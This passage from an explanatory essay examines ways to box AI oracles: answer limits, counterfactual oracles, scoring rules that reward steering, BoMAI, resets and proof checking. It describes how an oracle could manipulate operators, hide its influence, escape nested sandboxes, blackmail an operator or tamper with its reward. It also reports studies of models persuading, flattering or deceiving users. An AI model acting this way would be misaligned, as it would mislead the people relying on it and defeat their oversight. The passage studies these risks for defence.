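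The point about encoding is correct, but the scenario also depends on several other conditions. The oracle must have a goal that extends beyond the current question, and it must pursue that goal over a long series of answers, which would be harder if it were reset between questions. The operators must ask questions whose answers spell out the procedure in the right order, then assemble the result and act on it without checking what it does.

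The middle assumption is the weakest. A one-kilobyte program contains 8,192 bits. Asking whether each bit is a 1, at one question a minute for eight hours a day, would take the operators 17 working days, so nobody would do it by accident. A malicious or impatient user might deliberately rebuild the unrestricted channel by automating the questions, but a counter that stops the system after a set number of answers would prevent this.

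A more plausible version needs no code. If operators ask twenty ordinary yes-or-no questions and let each answer decide what they do next, the oracle is choosing among 2²⁰, or about a million, possible courses of action. Because the operators write the questions, they can leave out any option they know to be harmful, but they can't rule out consequences they don't foresee. For example, confirming a mathematical conjecture might lead to research with applications that the oracle anticipated and the mathematicians didn't. Steering events this way would require extraordinary foresight, and a longer chain of events would give other people more chances to disrupt it.

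*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) formalises the proposal as a "low-bandwidth oracle". As a worst case, it assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants release above everything else, and that some message would achieve it. The defence is to restrict the oracle to a list of allowed answers that contains no such message. To draw up the list, operators would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

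Combining answers can defeat a limit on message length. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. Each half is safe alone, but together they could form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the operators can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before consulting the second.

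The design depends on knowing how short a dangerous message can be, and Armstrong and O'Rourke offer no way to measure that. It also defines danger as release, so a list of answers can be safe in their sense and still change what people do. In one of their examples, an oracle picks the company whose shares will perform best over the next week. Investors who hear the answer may buy the shares and make it come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard questions as worst when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

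The forum argument is right that limiting an oracle to yes-or-no answers guarantees nothing, but it does not show that such an oracle is as dangerous as one that writes freely. An oracle that writes freely can propose and argue for options nobody had considered, while a yes-or-no oracle depends on its operators to put every option into words.

### What short answers cost

That dependence is also the main drawback. In Mainz, the useful part of the model's output was a finding on a scan that nobody on the tumour board had checked. A yes-or-no system would have helped only if a doctor had thought to ask about that finding, and that doctor would have had little need for the model. Some tasks, such as writing software or designing a molecule, require output too long to fit into a few bits.

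When the researchers restricted the AI in the debating experiments, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

Short answers are also harder to evaluate. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss asking an oracle which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. If the operators fund only its choice, they have nothing to compare the result with. The proposed remedy is to fund a second project picked at random and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The operators would then be paying for an extra research project to evaluate one short answer.

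A system that can say less also takes longer to study. Suppose the correct answer to half of an auditor's questions is "yes", and a slanted system answers "yes" 60% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, the auditor would need about 200 answers for a good chance of detecting the slant. With a few paragraphs of ordinary text, the auditor might detect it much sooner, by noticing that the system keeps omitting an alternative or that an argument doesn't hold up.

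Removing the reasons from the AI's answers may be a particularly poor way to limit its influence. If the trolley and pension results carry over to technical questions, an answer without reasons influences people about as much as one with them, and the operators lose an explanation they could have checked.

Short answers are less useful, which also makes the limit harder to maintain. Operators will ask follow-up questions when one-word answers don't tell them enough, and each follow-up adds another bit. After 500 follow-ups, the system has sent as much information as a 50-word reply, which the limit was meant to prevent.

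## Limiting what the AI knows and what it gains from its answers

A system whose output is limited can still choose among the permitted messages. Operators can try to make that choice harmless by withholding information about the people who will read the messages, or by giving the system nothing to gain from influencing them.

### Keeping the system ignorant of people

Withholding a reader's name, job and personal history stops a system from tailoring its answer to that reader. This probably removes only a little of its influence, since the models in the British political experiments persuaded people mainly with facts about the subject. Operators can't withhold those facts from a system they want to consult on it.

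A stricter rule would withhold all information about human beings. Developers could train a model only on the structures and properties of molecules, and it might predict which compounds are toxic without any information about the chemists who use it. It couldn't explain its predictions in English, though, because learning English from text also means learning about the people who wrote it.

Answering questions about society requires the knowledge that this rule would withhold. Suppose a finance ministry asks whether savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. A useful answer depends on how savers react to rumours, whom they trust, and how many will join a queue because they see others in it. The same knowledge would let the system predict how savers would react to its own forecast, which they might hear just as they hear rumours.

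Technical questions also give information away. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that a very capable system could deduce a great deal from any question. A question about cooling a hall full of servers, for example, reveals that the operators run a lot of computers and find heat a problem. Operators couldn't judge how much they had revealed unless they could draw inferences as well as the system can. Armstrong sees one case where restricting input helps. If operators put the same question to several different oracles that know nothing of each other's aims, the oracles are unlikely to tell the same lie.

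### Resets and simulated worlds

Armstrong considers it more useful to reset the system to the same state after each question, so that it can't remember which arguments worked on which operator or carry a plan from one session to the next. An oracle that planned to tell the truth for a year and then exploit the trust it had earned would have trouble knowing when a year had passed.

After a reset, the operators still remember what the system wrote. If an engineer pastes last week's answer into this week's question, the system gets part of its memory back. A reset also leaves the system's habits in place. The agent in the analyst trial usually made the same choices when nobody had assigned it a side. In the same way, a system can push its readers in one direction for months without remembering those readers.

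Operators can also mislead the system about where it is by running it on a virtual machine inside another virtual machine, so that if it breaks out of the inner one, it is still inside the outer one. Armstrong thinks such fake levels of reality are useful for a highly technical system that answers highly technical questions. David Chalmers's proposal to simulate an entire world goes further because it also hides the observers.

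A system in an invented world could still prove a theorem, or design an alloy if that world has the same physics as ours. It couldn't forecast a run on a German bank unless the simulation contained Germany and its savers. The system also learns more about its readers from each real fact that the developers add to improve its forecasts.

### How a score for accuracy rewards steering

Operators might accept that the system has to know about people, and reward it only for being right. An oracle with no aim except accuracy has no reason to manipulate anyone if its forecasts can't affect what it forecasts. But a forecast of a bank run can help to cause one, which would make the forecast right.

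Let q be the probability of a run that the oracle announces, and suppose that savers' reactions make the actual chance 0.1 + 0.8q. The operators score the forecast by squared error. They count a run as 1 and no run as 0, subtract q, and square the result, so a lower score is better. The expected error is

(0.1 + 0.8q)(1 − q)² + (0.9 − 0.8q)q² = 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q².

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
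|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people read it. It also has the worst score in the table, because an outcome with even odds is hard to predict. The oracle scores better by pushing savers towards one extreme, which makes the outcome more predictable. Announcing 0% or 100% scores equally well, so an oracle whose only goal is a good score has no reason to prefer a sound bank to a failing one. It can make a run 90% likely even though it has no goal of gaining money, power or release.

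Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a similar example, in which a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run. Their formula for how savers react gives three self-consistent forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared-error scoring, however, the single best forecast is that a run is certain, and announcing it makes a run about 95% likely.

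Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that the problem arises with every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. Such a rule gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report what they believe, provided the report can't affect the outcome. For every such rule, there are situations where a self-consistent forecast exists but a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, this is almost always the case. In 948 random simulated cases with five possible outcomes each, the combined error in the best-scoring forecast's five probabilities averaged 0.10. The cases were artificial, and a forecast about a real bank might affect savers much less.

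Better scoring rules help in some cases. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a simple class of rules for yes-or-no forecasts that removes the incentive to manipulate in Chan's model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that rules for two outcomes can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistent if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects events. But such rules must penalize an error at some probabilities vastly more than the same error at others, and no rule can achieve this closeness with three or more outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes competition between predictors. If each is rewarded only for the amount by which it beats its rival, neither gains from making the world easier for both to predict.

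A self-consistent forecast is honest, but it can still do harm. In the table, the self-consistent forecast makes a run 50% likely, while the less accurate forecast of 20% makes it 26% likely.

How often any of this matters depends on who reads the forecast, because a forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, therefore goes too far in holding that predictions about people always change what they predict. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which is about prediction markets, says more narrowly that a public forecast has this effect only if it is common knowledge for long enough that people organise their behaviour around it. Three operators reading a forecast in a locked room would not start a bank run, though one who worked for the central bank might.

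A forecast can also make itself wrong. An election forecast may keep the favourite's supporters at home because they think their candidate has already won. Sometimes there may be no correct forecast. If the central bank rescues a bank whenever the oracle puts the chance of failure above 50%, any forecast above 50% will be too high because the rescue makes failure less likely, while a lower forecast may be too low because no rescue comes.

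*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends asking a conditional question instead. The ministry could ask how likely the bank is to fail if savers withdraw a tenth of their deposits. If the forecast can affect the bank only through withdrawals, the right answer is the same whatever the oracle announces. Ordinary scoring rules still generally don't reward that answer, so the paper develops new ones to reward it.

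### An oracle that scores only when nobody reads its answer

The counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke designed gets its reward only on occasions when its answer can't influence anyone. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as whether a bank will suffer a run by Friday.
2. The oracle writes an answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw decides, with a small probability such as 1 in 100, that nobody will ever see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
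4. After an erasure, an automatic system waits until Friday, compares the hidden answer with what happened, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
5. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do the operators read its answer.

The oracle's reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 if people read it, F is the quantity the oracle is asked about, o is its answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can therefore improve its expected reward only by being accurate when its answer is erased and can't affect F. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

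Suppose the chance of a run is 20% when savers see no forecast, so the oracle reports 20%. It gains nothing by frightening or reassuring savers, because forecasts they see don't count toward its score. But the forecast still influences them when the ministry publishes it. The chance of a run rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 26%, so the published forecast is six percentage points too low.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit when nobody saw the prediction. When people did see it, the profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 if the prediction were hidden made 7.8 when people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions that it learned from, but not on the published ones. For that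 company, only a published prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate. In this example, the accurate published prediction would have influenced the profit more than the inaccurate one.

People sometimes need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. For example, a city planning for floods wants to know how many people would drown if nobody gave a warning.

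The oracle would learn slowly under this design, because it learns only from erased answers. At ten questions a day and one erasure in 100, it would get about three training examples a month. More frequent erasures would help it learn faster, but the operators would lose more of the answers they asked for. Forecasts for the next decade would take a decade to score. The design also requires questions whose outcomes a machine can measure without help from the oracle's answer. For example, to ask whether a medical treatment works, the operators have to be willing to test it after an erasure, even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer.

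The operators also cannot ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. The same problem could arise by accident if several banks ran counterfactual oracles with separate random draws. One bank's erased answers would describe a market in which traders were reading the other banks' forecasts, so the oracles might learn from each other's influence.

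In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) restates the design in machine learning terms. The random draw comes after the answer, so the system can't tell which answers will count for training and can't behave well only on those. Wei Dai still criticises Armstrong and O'Rourke for calling the design safe. For instance, an oracle that predicts a hostile group will seize control of its reward might write what that group would want. Training might also produce a system that pursues something other than the score.

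Later proposals try to keep the benefit without losing any answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* limits erasures to the imaginary world that the system uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a predictor for the probability of an event, assuming that someone deletes its output immediately. If that assumption contradicts the predictor's training data, any probability could look valid. A second copy of the predictor therefore estimates whether showing the answer to people would cause harm. In the bank example, the second copy could warn the ministry that publishing the 20% forecast would raise the risk to 26%, but the ministry would have to decide whether to trust that warning too.

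*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes never feeding the consequences of a system's predictions back into its training. The predictor can still answer questions about what an action would cause. When several forecasts would each come true if published, separate software chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the newspaper example, it might choose 10% over 60% or 90%. Someone still has to decide how much risk the bank will face, but others can see that decision and object to it.

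### Few answers and a reward that ends with each one

Operators always read the answers of Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle. The oracle must choose from a short list of safe answers, and its reward must depend on one answer at a time. If its reward depended on a series of answers, it might give a less accurate answer now to set up a larger reward later. For example, operators might ask which share will do best this week, score the oracle's choice from 1 for the best performer down to 0 for the worst, and then end the episode.

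The remaining condition is that the question should ideally be about an outcome that does not depend on the answer, such as the date of an eclipse. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow "top answer preserving" questions, for which the answer with the highest expected reward is the same as it would be if the oracle stayed silent.

A yes-or-no question about the bank run fails this test. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of a run is 20%, so "no" is clearly the best answer. But if savers treat "yes" as a forecast of 100% and "no" as a forecast of 0%, each answer has a 90% chance of coming true. Even with only two permitted answers, the oracle has as much to gain from causing a run as from preventing one.

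If savers reacted less, so that "yes" raised the chance of a run to only 30%, "no" would remain the best answer and the question would pass. The test therefore permits some influence, as long as it doesn't change which answer is best. To tell whether a question passes, operators also need a good idea of how people will react, which may be what they hoped to learn from the oracle.

### A box with the operator inside

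*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a boxed AI whose operator is also inside the box. The system is called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is "myopic" because it plans only for the rewards of the current session, or episode.

BoMAI's computer stands in a sealed room with one door. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining rewards are set to zero. BoMAI's rewards for the episode are therefore fixed before anything it wrote can affect the outside world. Even if it had a plan for taking over a country, carrying it out would not increase those rewards.

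The sealed room doesn't stop BoMAI from influencing the operator during the episode, and the reward encourages it to. The operator is there to judge work that a machine can't score, such as a research proposal, and Cohen and colleagues write that having a person in the room "is not a safety measure". They acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only so far as the operator can tell the difference. The operator has to judge the work inside the sealed room and can't run an experiment elsewhere or call a colleague.

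Cohen invited criticism of an earlier version in an online post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and Wei Dai replied with an example. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI truthfully answers "yes", the operator leaves for the hospital and the remaining rewards are zero. With 50 exchanges left, BoMAI could lose up to 50 points by telling the truth, so it would score better by answering "no". Cohen conceded that the design can elicit an answer that sounds plausible to the operator, but not necessarily the true answer to a difficult question. Paul Christiano objected that anyone relying on such answers in a complicated world would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

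Cohen and colleagues don't consider deception dangerous here, because people can recover from it. If a solution proves faulty, a better-informed team can go back in, hear a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument against it. This works if the team discovers the fault before it has done much damage. A laboratory might lose a few months to a flawed plan for a new battery, but if the plan is for treating patients, some of them could die before the team finds the fault.

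Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. But an operator who does nothing also gives up whatever they came to learn. This defence also works only if the operator recognises the threat, and Cohen and colleagues say that an operator could unknowingly become the system's agent.

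Even without a threat, the operator leaves with whatever beliefs the session produced. BoMAI has no incentive to influence what those beliefs lead to, so a deliberate long-term campaign is unlikely. But it does have an incentive to leave the operator very impressed, and an operator who is too impressed with a proposal may persuade others to adopt it. For simple tasks, Cohen and colleagues would replace the operator with an automatic scorer, so there would be no one in the room for BoMAI to impress.

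The proof that BoMAI will not seek power outside its box depends on strong assumptions. One is that the system's collection of possible world-models includes the true one. Guaranteeing this would require a collection so large that no real computer could run the system.

BoMAI might model its reward as the number stored in a memory cell, rather than the number the operator typed. It could then gain from tricking the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that alters the cell. The design discourages this by favouring world-models that need little memory during an episode. It also assumes that an accurate model of the room alone needs less memory than one that also follows events outside. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This fits the assumption, but those programs were not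 modelling a person who might tamper with their computer.

The guarantee also applies only after enough episodes, and operators cannot tell when they have run enough. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still describes BoMAI as impractical and offers only informal arguments about its behaviour before that point.

### Whether present language models meet the conditions

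| Restriction | Main condition | Present language models |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of people | Training data that reveals nothing about them | Fail, because they learn from human writing |
| Resets | No memory carried between sessions | Can pass, if operators turn off saved notes and files |
| Counterfactual oracle | Reward only for unread answers | Chatbots fail; a specialised forecaster could pass |
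| Low-bandwidth oracle | A fixed list of answers and no interest in later ones | Software can enforce the list, but not the lack of interest |
| BoMAI | A sealed room and a planner too large to run | Fail |

A language model's early training comes closest to removing the reward for steering. Developers train the model to predict the next word of existing texts, which its predictions can't change. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the usual measure of error in this training is a proper scoring rule.

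Training on new events can also avoid rewarding influence, if each update treats the latest outcome as fixed. In the bank example, if the oracle announced a 20% chance of a run, runs would happen 26% of the time, and training would move the forecast to 26%. The chance of a run would then rise to about 31%, and repeated updates would bring both the forecast and the actual chance to 50%. No update would reward the oracle for making savers more predictable, yet its forecasts would have raised the chance of a run from 20% to 50%.

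Developers usually train chatbots further on ratings of their answers by people or other models. A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for an answer that someone has read, but a chatbot is rewarded when a rater reads its answer and approves. This gives the chatbot much the same incentive as BoMAI to be convincing, but the chatbot is not confined to a sealed room.

A developer could build a counterfactual oracle to predict match results or share prices, because a machine can check those predictions. Building one for open-ended advice would be much harder, because no automatic system can measure whether an essay on pension reform was right. Telling an ordinary chatbot to assume that nobody will read its answer is not a substitute, because the instruction doesn't change which answers its earlier training rewarded.

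Several designs also need a system that optimizes only for the current episode, and short training episodes don't guarantee this. A participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's post described a simple training method that scrambles a model completely after each failure and leaves it unchanged after each success. Although each update depends on only one episode, over a long enough run the surviving model will be one that succeeds in every later episode, and it might do so by using its answers to make later questions easier.

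Most common training methods don't select models in this way, but another participant thought they might still produce a model that cares about later episodes, if such models are simpler or easier to find. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* discusses a related concern about its own proposal. A perfectly honest predictor would be indifferent to the consequences of its answers, but training might produce dangerous predictors before it produces an honest one.

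## Checking answers before acting on them

Operators can test a system's answer before acting on it, whatever the system knows or gains from its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised people who consult an oracle to ask narrow questions, preferably ones whose answers they can verify, understand and, if necessary, reverse.

Verification helps most when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Someone factoring 8,051 by hand might try 22 prime numbers before finding that 83 divides it. If an oracle answers "83 × 97", they can confirm it with a single multiplication. That multiplication gives them reason to believe the answer even if the oracle is dishonest.

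Readers who understand an answer can look for the evidence themselves, as a radiologist can when a model marks a spot on a scan. If an error gets through, it does less damage when the decision can be reversed. A town engineer who closes a bridge to lorries on a system's advice can reopen it next month, but can't undo a demolition. But even a reversible decision stays in force until somebody notices that it was a mistake.

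### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can do the checking. In the programming language Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, so persuasive writing can't get a faulty proof accepted. Readers have equally good reason to believe a theorem whether the proof Lean accepted came from a hostile system or a friendly one.

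Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic used AI to write a Lean proof of it that was 13 million lines long, and asked a mathematician who blogs about Lean to look at it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how the blogger's own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nobody can read that much code, but readers needed only the statement of the theorem and the checker's verdict to believe the result. A strict limit on output would have ruled this proof out.

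The computer running the checker needs protection, however, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. The blogger ran the code in a sandbox for this reason. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a proof of something false.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, some checked and some not. About 45% came with some Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that a further 14 proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics.

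The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that checking works. All three papers failed because of one error, and since about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, a random error would probably have occurred among those anyway. The way Lean works is better evidence, because it rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow. Readers of an unchecked paper have to find a wrong sign themselves, guided by an explanation from the same system that made the mistake.

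### What the checker leaves open

A checked proof establishes only the statement written in the code, which may not be what people meant. Xena gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof of it.

A mathematician who knows Lean would spot that mistake quickly, but other statements are much harder to check. One version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of its code contain the definitions needed to state the theorem. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult definitions.

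Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI had not said that Lean confirmed it, and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, the blogger still knew of no systematic check, but had no reason to expect the statements to fail one.

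The same gap appeared on a smaller scale in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A single space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure would disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) cites a build report in which Lean accepted a proof of one such counterexample. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but the Lean check covers only that one, so readers have to follow the papers for the larger result.

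Confirming that a formal statement matches the original claim takes more effort when one system works on both. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, helped people write the manuscripts and then translated each argument into Lean. Someone who reads only the manuscript is relying on the model to have translated the argument correctly.

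A proof checker cannot show whether a problem was worth solving. The research group Epoch AI tests models on open conjectures in Lean because "an accepted proof is a proof", but its staff still had to decide which conjectures were mathematically interesting. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it received, and mathematicians will probably spend more time on the consequences of those results than on the remaining problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the "top 500" open problems among the apparent solutions, but that ranking reflects AI judgments of importance.

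Every proof could therefore be correct while AI still influenced what mathematicians work on. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, raises the related concern that mathematics could lose control of its own research agenda if technical feasibility or commercial interests determine what people study (summarised in Universiteit Leiden, 2026). A system with its own aim could add to this effect by withholding some of its solutions.

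### Conspiracy theories and corrections

Most questions have no equivalent of Lean, so readers have to judge the claims themselves. Costello and colleagues tested how well people do this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, gave reasons for and against it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model instructed either to promote the theory or to argue against it, and rated their belief again. In three of the experiments, the model was also allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

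| Model | Change in belief when promoting the theory, in points | Change in belief when arguing against it, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, these models raised belief about as effectively as they lowered it. The exception was a seventh model, GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points. Large changes were still more common when the models argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

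Participants who had heard an AI promote a theory then learned that the AI had probably made false claims, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted those claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. GPT-4o also reversed the effects of the newer models in the fourth experiment, so a corrector doesn't have to be as capable as the system it corrects.

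GPT-4o had advantages that the operators of a boxed system would lack. It could read the entire earlier conversation and the persuader's hidden instructions, so it had a record of which way the persuader had been pushing. It could also draw on public evidence about well-known theories, whereas operators often consult a system about questions nobody has answered. The correction also came within minutes, before anyone had acted on the false belief.

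Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the share of false claims in its case for the theories from 23% to 6%. It became about two-thirds less effective at promoting them, but its effectiveness at arguing against them did not detectably change. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not try to promote the theory, often because the facts led it to argue against it. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before.

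Costello and colleagues recruited the participants for this test separately and did not preregister it, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The instruction also works only if the system obeys it, which is a more serious problem for boxing. GPT-4o mostly obeyed, but a system with its own aims might not.

When a model promoted a theory, people's willingness to speak publicly changed much less than their private beliefs. In the last experiment, Claude and Grok increased the share of people who would post in support of a theory by only about 9 percentage points when promoting it, which could be due to chance. Arguments against a theory reduced that share by 24 points. People may be more careful about a claim when others will see their name on it. The posts were hypothetical, but the result gives operators some reason to require staff to defend a system's claims to colleagues before acting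 on them.

### Warnings, prior views and second opinions

Researchers have tested warnings more thoroughly than other defences, with discouraging results. In a follow-up to work on reducing conspiracy beliefs, described in the science magazine Nautilus, participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds and were told to argue back, but it persuaded them just as well. This may not be a failure, because the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, and a warning that made people dismiss it could have left them worse informed.

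In the experiments with slanted autocomplete, warning people about the bias beforehand also failed, and telling them afterwards worked no better, according to Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments may have worked better because they rebutted particular claims, while a general notice of bias leaves readers to work out which beliefs to revise.

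Knowing how an influence works may not help much either. Requarth describes a 1997 Stanford experiment in which a computer praised people's performance in a guessing game. Some knew that the praise was unrelated to how they had played but still rated their performance higher than people who received neutral feedback. In a more recent study, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

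A second defence is for readers to write down their own view before they see the system's answer. All the participants in the conspiracy experiments first wrote down their view and their reasons for it, and still changed their minds. Because everyone did this, the experiments can't show whether their views would have changed more if they hadn't. The Mainz tumour board also decided first, and changed one recommendation in 17 after reading the models' text, but there was no comparison board that read the text before deciding.

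People who write down their view before consulting an AI can at least measure how far they have moved. Writing down only a conclusion helps less because, as Requarth points out, someone can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still come away thinking about different questions. An engineer who notes beforehand that the main concern is traffic might then notice that the discussion has turned entirely to cost. None of these studies tested this kind of record.

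Whether having several people read the answer is safer than relying on one depends on how they combine their opinions. Suppose three analysts use the same agent, it favours the same option each time, and each analyst independently follows it 86% of the time, the rate in the coin-flip trial. A majority will then follow the agent about 95% of the time, so a vote strengthens its influence. At least one analyst will disagree 36% of the time. Operators would do better to treat any disagreement as a reason to investigate, and to have someone work on the question without seeing the answer. The figures for the panel are calculated, and none of the experiments here compared such panels with single readers.

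Readers can also ask the system for the best case on each side. This takes little effort and would bring up alternatives that a one-sided answer leaves out. But the same system writes both cases, so if it favors one side, it could make the other case slightly weaker without saying anything false. A different model might write a fairer opposing case, though models trained on similar text may miss the same things. The closest evidence comes from the conspiracy corrections, which showed that a second model can undo a first model's influence when it can identify what to correct. They didn't test asking one model for both sides.

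### When readers argue back

Asking follow-up questions is probably the most natural way to check an answer, but the replies come from the system being checked. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's advice on which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 of their prompts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the whole study included 244 consultants.

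When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but did not change its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing".

A good adviser should offer a sceptical client extra evidence when the answer is right, but GPT-4 defended wrong answers too. The study describes the model's tactics in detail, but Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in because of them. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may respond differently.

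Some models have the opposite fault of agreeing too readily. Requarth cites a 2026 study in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Challenging a model's answer doesn't help a user check it if the model always defends its answer or always backs down, because the model responds the same way whether the answer was right or wrong.

The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another system's output. They also suggest training staff to recognise persuasive tactics and asking models for neutral, academic answers. They did not test any of these remedies. The argument for checking facts elsewhere is the strongest, since a company's published accounts don't change when someone questions a chatbot's reading of them. A judge agent could still be wrong, and its criticism also influences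 the people who read it.

### True statements and defensible choices

Even a perfect fact-checker would miss influence that works through true statements. Using facts selectively to mislead is called "paltering". For example, a model could mention a suspicious coincidence and leave out the ordinary explanation. Costello and colleagues think paltering explains how GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories after they told it to be accurate. In the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief still rose by about 5 points when the model was promoting a theory.

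A careful reader can sometimes find the missing fact by checking other sources. But when the system makes a defensible choice, as the farming analysts' agent did when it favoured one measure of productivity over another, there may be no missing fact to find. A proof checker could confirm the arithmetic that follows from either measure, but it couldn't determine which kind of productivity the cooperative should care about.

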